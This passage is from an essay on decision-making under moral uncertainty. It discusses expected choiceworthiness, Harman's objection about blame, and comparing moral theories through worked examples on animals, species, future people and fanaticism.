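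Their scheme also applies to people who don't accept it. A critic could ask why, in that case, act consequentialism can't also apply to Susan and require her to save Charlotte. Bykvist can answer that it does apply to her, and that giving Charlotte the whole vial is still the right act. But Susan can't work out that act consequentialism requires this, whereas she can work out what maximizes expected value, even if she doubts the rule.

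### Blame and false moral views

Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think she deserves praise for it, because she has done her best to find out what is right and is avoiding the risk of a much worse wrong. Harman thinks that letting moral beliefs guide people in this way would excuse far too much:

1. If what people should do depends on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it.
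2. People are not to blame for doing what they should do given their state of mind.
3. So someone who is certain of a false moral view is not to blame for acting on it.
4. But such people can be to blame.
5. So what people should do doesn't depend on their moral credences in this way.

Harman supports step 4 with the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, whereas a woman who gives her husband poison with every reason to think it is medicine doesn't know that she is poisoning him. On Harman's own view, which she calls Actualism, what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true.

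MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. They say Susan is different because she has considered all the evidence and moral arguments available to her. But Harman had already imagined a Max who has thought about morality as much as most people do and has listened to the arguments against him. Harman would still blame him, because she thinks that failing to see what is wrong with killing innocent people is itself a failure to care about them. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who has done her best has done all we can expect, but this won't persuade anyone who already blames the thoughtful Max.

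Bykvist can give a better reply by distinguishing what is right from what is rational. If expected value determines only what is rational, Max may be acting rationally and still be guilty of murder, so step 2 no longer applies. Harman anticipates a similar reply and objects that advice of this kind would be uninteresting. She compares it to telling Nora what to believe about the age of the Earth if she ignores the scientists and relies only on Tom, who says it is 6,000 years old. But Nora would be ignoring most of her evidence, whereas Susan's calculation includes everything she believes about the facts and about value.

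The reply has an awkward result. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but a conservative speaker has left him with a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, breaking his promise has the higher expected value. Bykvist can say that breaking it would be wrong and that Bob's daughter would have every right to resent it, but he may have to add that it would be rational. MacAskill and colleagues mention that one could exclude obviously unreasonable moral views. That would resolve Bob's case, but someone would have to decide which views to exclude, and many thoughtful people have believed that animals count for nothing.

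### Moral and factual recklessness

Harman and Weatherson accept that a doctor who is unsure about the facts should choose the safe drug, but they deny that moral doubts call for the same caution. Field argues that we should judge moral and factual recklessness in the same way.

Weatherson's main example is Martha, who has studied the arguments about eating meat and is fairly sure that it is permissible. It seems fine for her to order a steak, even though tofu would carry no moral risk. Field replies that people also drive to art galleries, knowing that they might kill someone on the way, and nobody concludes that factual recklessness is harmless, only that some risks are small enough to take. The quality of the evidence matters too. Nora, a philosophy student, is just as confident as Martha, but only because eating meat seems natural to her and most people around her do it. Field thinks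 Nora's choice is much more reckless.

Expected value can explain why Martha's risk might be acceptable. Suppose the steak would give her 15 units more pleasure than the tofu, and eating it would do 100 units of harm (an invented figure) if animals matter. If her credence that they matter is 0.1, the expected harm is 10 units and she can order the steak, but at 0.2 it is 20 units and she should have the tofu.

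Field also suggests that Martha would look less innocent if she were choosing to eat meat for life. But a lifetime multiplies the pleasure as well as the possible harm, so if each steak is worth the risk, a thousand may be too. The example may show only that people are reluctant to blame someone for one dinner, an explanation Field also offers.

Another worry is that moral caution would stop people from challenging the prejudices of their time. If Rosa Parks had treated widespread disagreement as a reason for doubt, she might have concluded that protesting was too risky. Field replies that disagreement should lower people's confidence only if those who disagree are equally well informed and free from bias, and that defenders of an unjust system often aren't. This reply protects reformers who have good evidence for their views, but it doesn't answer Harman's point that mistakes about value,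 unlike mistakes about facts, can show a lack of concern for others.

### People who do not care

If rational choice depends on preferences, Bykvist's advice may not apply to people who don't want to act rightly. MacAskill and colleagues attribute this objection to Zimmerman. If a landowner cares only about profit, for example, draining the marsh may be rational for him, whatever he believes about the frog.

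They reply that he would still be doing something that a rational and conscientious person with his moral credences wouldn't do, and that his act therefore falls short of a virtue. We can judge acts this way without looking at motives. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the correct change only because it is good for business, does what an honest person would do. This reply allows us to criticize the landowner, but it gives him no reason he would recognize for leaving the marsh alone. A more radical answer, which Tarsney (2017) develops in a doctoral thesis, bases the requirements of rationality on people's beliefs about value, whatever they want. The landowner's own doubts about the frog could then make draining the marsh irrational.

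In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) lists Bykvist's 2014 chapter among accounts that borrow decision theory but largely or entirely leave out what people actually want. Makins would instead have people ask how much they would desire each option if a given moral theory were true, so that self-interest could count as well. On Field's account, Bykvist does appeal to preferences, but to those of a conscientious person rather than the landowner's.

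By 2020 Bykvist and his co-authors no longer relied on calling the second "ought" rational, and allowed that it could instead be a second-level moral "ought" for deciding what to do when one doesn't know what is right. To stay neutral between these two readings, they use the word "appropriate". One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. It is therefore appropriate for Susan to split the drug, although doing so is wrong. Draining the marsh can be inappropriate for the landowner even though it suits his preferences perfectly.

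This neutrality weakens Bykvist's reply to Harman. If the second "ought" is moral, he can't say that it concerns only rationality, and her argument about blame applies again. The book also leaves open whether to use the credences people actually have or the ones they ought to have. If a farmer is certain, against good evidence, that his pigs' pain doesn't matter, ignoring it could be appropriate given his actual credences but inappropriate given the ones he ought to have.

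## How to put animals, nature and future people into the calculation

The default rule in MacAskill and colleagues' book is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory.

Expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σᵢ p(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ

Here p(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to that theory. For a consequentialist, reasons come from value, so the rule works much like maximizing expectable value. Cecchinato (2023), in *Consequentialism and Climate Change*, reads Bykvist's 2014 chapter as recommending much the same approach.

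Besides credences, this requires each theory to imply how much better one option is than another. The theories also need a common unit, so that a difference of 10 on one is as large as a difference of 10 on another.

People could avoid the need for a common unit by following whichever theory they think most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that the advice would then depend on how finely people divide the theories. To adapt their example, imagine someone with a credence of 0.4 that only humans matter and 0.6 that animals matter too. She sides with the animals, but then notices that the 0.6 covers two views, that animals count fully and that they count half as much, and she gives each 0.3. The theory she thinks most likely is now that only humans matter, although she is as confident as before that animals matter. She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but that rule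 ignores how much is at stake, and Susan could never split the drug if she followed it.

The book also argues that necessary truths, such as those of morality, can have probabilities between 0 and 1. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is a necessary matter too, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. Another of the book's characters, Sophie, is certain that she shouldn't eat chickens if they are persons. She isn't sure whether they are, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

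These arguments support treating doubt about facts and doubt about values alike. They don't show that maximizing expected value is the right response to either. The authors accept that if people should be more cautious about facts than maximizing expected value requires, they should be equally cautious about values.

### What a species would have to be worth

Suppose a dam would give people 30 units of welfare but leave a species of river fish with a 10% chance of survival (the figures are invented). Protecting the river would give people no extra welfare but give the fish a 50% chance. The council has a credence of 0.4 that the species has some value V of its own, and 0.6 that it has none.

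- Protecting the river: 0.4 × 0.5 × V = 0.2V
- Building the dam: 30 + (0.4 × 0.1 × V) = 30 + 0.04V

Protection is the better choice only if V exceeds 187.5, which is over six times the dam's value to people. If the council's credence doubled to 0.8, V would only need to exceed 93.75. If a breeding programme raised the fish's chance of surviving the dam to 30%, V would need to exceed 375. Biologists can improve the survival estimates, and philosophical arguments can change the credence, but the method does not provide a value for V.

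The council could spread its credence over several values. If it gives a credence of 0.3 to V being 100 and 0.1 to V being 1,000, the expected value of the species is 30 + 100 = 130. Protection raises the chance of survival by 0.4, so it is worth 0.4 × 130 = 52, which outweighs the dam's 30 units. Without the higher figure, protection would be worth only 12, so the result depends on a value to which the council gives a credence of just 0.1.

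V also has to be in the same units as human welfare. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but knows how he would trade one against the other if both did. He can use that exchange rate to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does. Beth has the same doubts but thinks the two would be incomparable if both mattered, so she has no rate to use. Similarly, a councillor can give V a value if she knows how much human welfare she would give up for a species if both mattered, but not if she thinks the two would be incomparable.

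### Comparing one theory with another

Sceptics doubt that anyone can compare theories in this way. Doubling all of a theory's numbers doesn't change how it ranks options, so the choice of unit looks arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. The two agree completely about humans, so it is natural to give a human life the same value on both. If that value is 1, and an animal's life is worth half as much on the second theory, then a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second.

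Some philosophers would instead rescale the theories so that the best and worst options get the same scores on each. The full world would then score 100 on both. But a world with only the 100 humans would score 100 on the first theory and only 20 on the second. Anyone who came to care about animals would have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought, which seems wrong.

According to *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024), the book's own explanation is that many theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't depend on any of them. If so, there is a fact about how the fish compare with the dam, but the council still has to discover it.

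Bykvist argues in his essay on uncertainty and utilitarianism that comparisons are easier between closely related theories. Utilitarianism and Kantianism have such different notions of value that comparing them seems impossible. But if someone is unsure whether pleasure or getting what one wants makes a life go well, both options are still views about what is good for individuals. By this standard, doubts about pigs should be easier to deal with than doubts about rivers, because they can concern how much a familiar kind of good counts. With a river or a tree, the doubt may be whether anything can be good for it. Cecchinato mentions the argument that an oak is like a stomach, which can function well or badly but has no welfare of its own.

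Makins thinks the comparison problem arises because people ask how much value each theory assigns to an option. If a councillor instead asks how much she would want the fish to survive, supposing that they had value of their own, her desires can provide a single scale. The drawback is that V then depends on her desires, so it will be low if she would care little about the fish even on that supposition.

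### Animals and the choice of unit

Suppose rescuers can save either one whale or one human. They have a credence of 0.5 that a whale's life is worth a quarter as much as a human's, and a credence of 0.5 that it is worth four times as much as a human's.

| | Whale is worth ¼ of a human | Whale is worth 4 humans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale's value, in humans | 0.25 | 4 | 2.125 |
| Human's value, in whales | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 |

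If we average in human units, the whale is worth 2.125 humans, so the rescuers should save the whale. If we average in whale units, the human is worth 2.125 whales, so they should save the human. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the results differ because the first calculation assumes that a human's life has the same value on both hypotheses, while the second assumes that a whale's life does.

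This resembles the two envelopes problem in decision theory. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Call the amount in yours X. The other seems equally likely to contain ½X or 2X, which averages 1.25X, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you either gain or lose $10 by swapping. The mistake is to treat X as one fixed amount, when it is $10 if you gain and $20 if you lose.

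Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to animals in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He thinks it can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. If pleasure consisted in the firing of certain neurons, and we already knew how much of this firing occurs in humans, we could use the human amount as the unit while we studied elephants. But when the uncertainty is moral, such as whether big brains matter more than small ones, he thinks there is no correct way to put the two views on one scale. He would instead imagine a "moral parliament", in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to divide resources.

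Derek Shiller replies in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), which defends the research group Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different farmed animals count. He proposes using human welfare as the fixed unit, because people know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, whatever turns out to be true about neurons and suffering. He also points out that the project mostly assumes one moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, so the uncertainty is largely about what animals feel, which is a factual question. Where moral theories differ, Shiller would look for something that is valuable for the same reasons on each theory and use it to set the scale. If pleasure is valuable for the same reasons on two theories, and autonomy is also valuable on one of them, a unit of pleasure can be worth the same on both.

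One commenter on the post objects that a human and an alien in exactly similar situations could each conclude that the other's life is worth more than its own. In the commenter's example, each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has the same number of neurons as itself, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. If value is proportional to the number of neurons, each calculates that the other's expected value is 3.025 times its own. A defender can reply that the two have different evidence, because each knows its own experience and not the other's.

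That may be a good reply if the doubt is about what the other creature feels. It is less helpful if the doubt is moral, since knowing how much a pricked finger hurts doesn't settle whether the same pain would matter less in a smaller brain. *Multiplier Arguments Are Often Flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that many people don't think a human life has roughly the same value on every moral view.

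The right unit may depend on why someone is unsure. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational, and now thinks the two are equally valuable. If he has decided that rationality adds nothing, human welfare is worth less than he thought and animal welfare is worth the same. He could instead have decided that animal welfare was worth more than he had thought. Both changes produce the same ratio, but only the second means that more is at stake in the world than he had believed. The rescuers should therefore ask whether they are unsure about the value of whales or about the value of humans. If they are unsure about both, they need to know more than the ratio.

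Climate policy needs these comparisons too. Cecchinato describes a prediction that warming will favour insects and parasites over larger, longer-lived species such as mammals. Without a way to compare welfare across these species, nobody can tell whether climate change will be good or bad for animals overall.

### Future people and extinction

The choice of unit can also reverse the verdict on the carbon tax, which in the earlier example takes 10 units of welfare from present people and gives 15 to future people. Suppose a member of the government has a credence of 0.4 that future welfare counts as much as present welfare and 0.6 that it counts half as much. The table gives the net value of the tax.

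| | Equal weight (0.4) | Half weight (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present welfare as the fixed unit | 5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Future welfare as the fixed unit | 5 | −5 | −1 |

The second row gives future welfare half the weight by counting present welfare double, so the tax's loss counts as 20 and its gain as 15. The member should support the tax on the first calculation and oppose it on the second. For any credence in equal weight between a third and a half, whether she should support the tax depends on which unit is fixed. It makes sense to fix the present unit if she suspects that distance in time makes welfare less valuable, and the future unit if she suspects that people's special ties to their contemporaries make their contemporaries' welfare count for more.

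Climate change will also affect how many people there are. One might hope to leave the missing lives out of the sum, on the grounds that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Cecchinato sets out an argument against this, using three populations:

| | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

C is better than B, because the second person is better off and nobody is worse off. If adding a happy person makes no difference to value, B and C are both exactly as good as A. But then C, being better than B, must also be better than A, which is a contradiction.

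A natural solution is to accept that happy lives add some value. According to Cecchinato, Bykvist points out in the 2014 chapter that people would still be unsure how much value such lives add.

A defender of neutrality can reply that A and B are incomparable rather than equally good. Someone may think that a career in law is neither better nor worse for her than one in music, and still think so after the law firm adds £100 to its offer. In the same way, C can be better than B without being better than A. This removes the contradiction, but it also leaves the calculation without a figure for the added life.

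Cecchinato applies the problem to having children. One study he quotes estimates that a US family that has one fewer child cuts emissions as much as 684 teenagers would by recycling thoroughly for the rest of their lives. A consequentialist also has to count what having the child would mean to the parents and how much value the child's own life would add. If nobody knows how much value that life would add, the emissions figure isn't enough to decide whether to have the child.

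Even a small credence that added lives count can be enough to justify a policy that reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a policy lowers present people's welfare by 10 million units and reduces the risk of extinction by 0.001. Extinction would prevent 10 billion lives, each with 50 units of welfare. If added lives count fully, the reduction in risk is worth 0.001 × 10 billion × 50 = 500 million units, so a credence of just over 2% that they do is enough to justify the policy. If extinction would prevent a thousand times as many lives, just over 0.002% is enough.

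Other hypotheses can have the opposite effect. Bykvist mentions the view that a new life makes things better only if it is above a certain level of happiness. On this view, some happy lives could make the world worse, so anyone with credence in it has to subtract something for those lives.

### Tiny credences in enormous values

MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from Brian Hedden in which the world's population could rise from 6 billion to 24 billion, which would halve average happiness but double total happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the rule favours the increase unless a person is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. They reply that such cases show at most that some pairs of theories can't be compared, not that no theories can be.

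Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous values can dominate it. Bykvist gives the example of someone who thinks there is a minuscule chance that brushing her teeth will cause a vast disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, maximizing expected value may require her to stop brushing. He concludes that one can accept the rule for ordinary risks, such as Julia's blind corner, without accepting it in every case. But he doesn't say where it stops applying, so it's unclear whether the rule covers the risk of extinction.

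Infinite values cause a worse problem. If the council has any credence that the fish are infinitely valuable, the dam and protection both have infinite expected value, so the rule can't rank the option that gives the fish a better chance above the other. If the council also has some credence that the same option is infinitely bad, its expected value is undefined. Baker quotes the 2020 book's admission that this problem "simply breaks MEC" (maximizing expected choiceworthiness). The book replies that the best solution to the problem for uncertainty about facts will probably also work for uncertainty about morality.

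Baker doubts this. One popular solution is to put an upper limit on how much anything can matter to a person, but limiting the person's own preferences doesn't remove moral theories with no such limit from the calculation. Someone who is unsure about morality will usually have some credence in one of these theories. For example, a world can always get better on the view that each added happy life is as valuable as the last.

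The book also has a method for theories that aren't comparable, which is to rescale them so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. This would stop an extreme theory from dominating, but Baker objects that it makes the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. That is a serious drawback, because sensitivity to stakes was the main advantage of maximizing expected choiceworthiness over following one's favourite theory.

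### How much the rule asks of people

Even without extreme cases, the rule may be too demanding. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries should give a large part of their income to the very poor, and under the rule even someone who is only slightly convinced may have to give. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she should also have some credence that she has better reason to spend the money on herself. They roughly estimate that giving about $3,200, enough to save a child's life, matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money does if he is wrong. So she should give if her credence in his view is at least 0.1, but perhaps not if it is below 0.01. The same reasoning would apply to gifts for conservation, except that people have much weaker intuitions about a frog's worth than about a child's.

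Horton and Ross argue in the *Philosophical Review* (2025) that the dominant views are still too demanding and leave no room for acts that go beyond duty. These views also can't guide people who have some credence in theories on which values are indeterminate, such as one that gives no exact answer to how many pigs' lives are worth one human life.

On this proposal, an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. Rationally permissible preferences determine which options are rationally permissible, and morally permissible preferences determine which are morally permissible. For example, morality may allow Alice either to care more about her own dinner than about strangers or to care about everyone equally. If so, she may buy either the meal or bed nets for strangers, and buying the nets can go beyond duty.

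In the dam example, suppose it is morally permissible to care about the fish as if V were anything from 100 to 500. The dam scores higher when V is 100 (34 to 20), and protection scores higher when V is 500 (100 to 50). The council may therefore choose either option without knowing the exact value of V, but it does need to know which preferences are permissible. If the lowest permissible figure were 200, protection would score higher throughout the range, and building the dam would be wrong.
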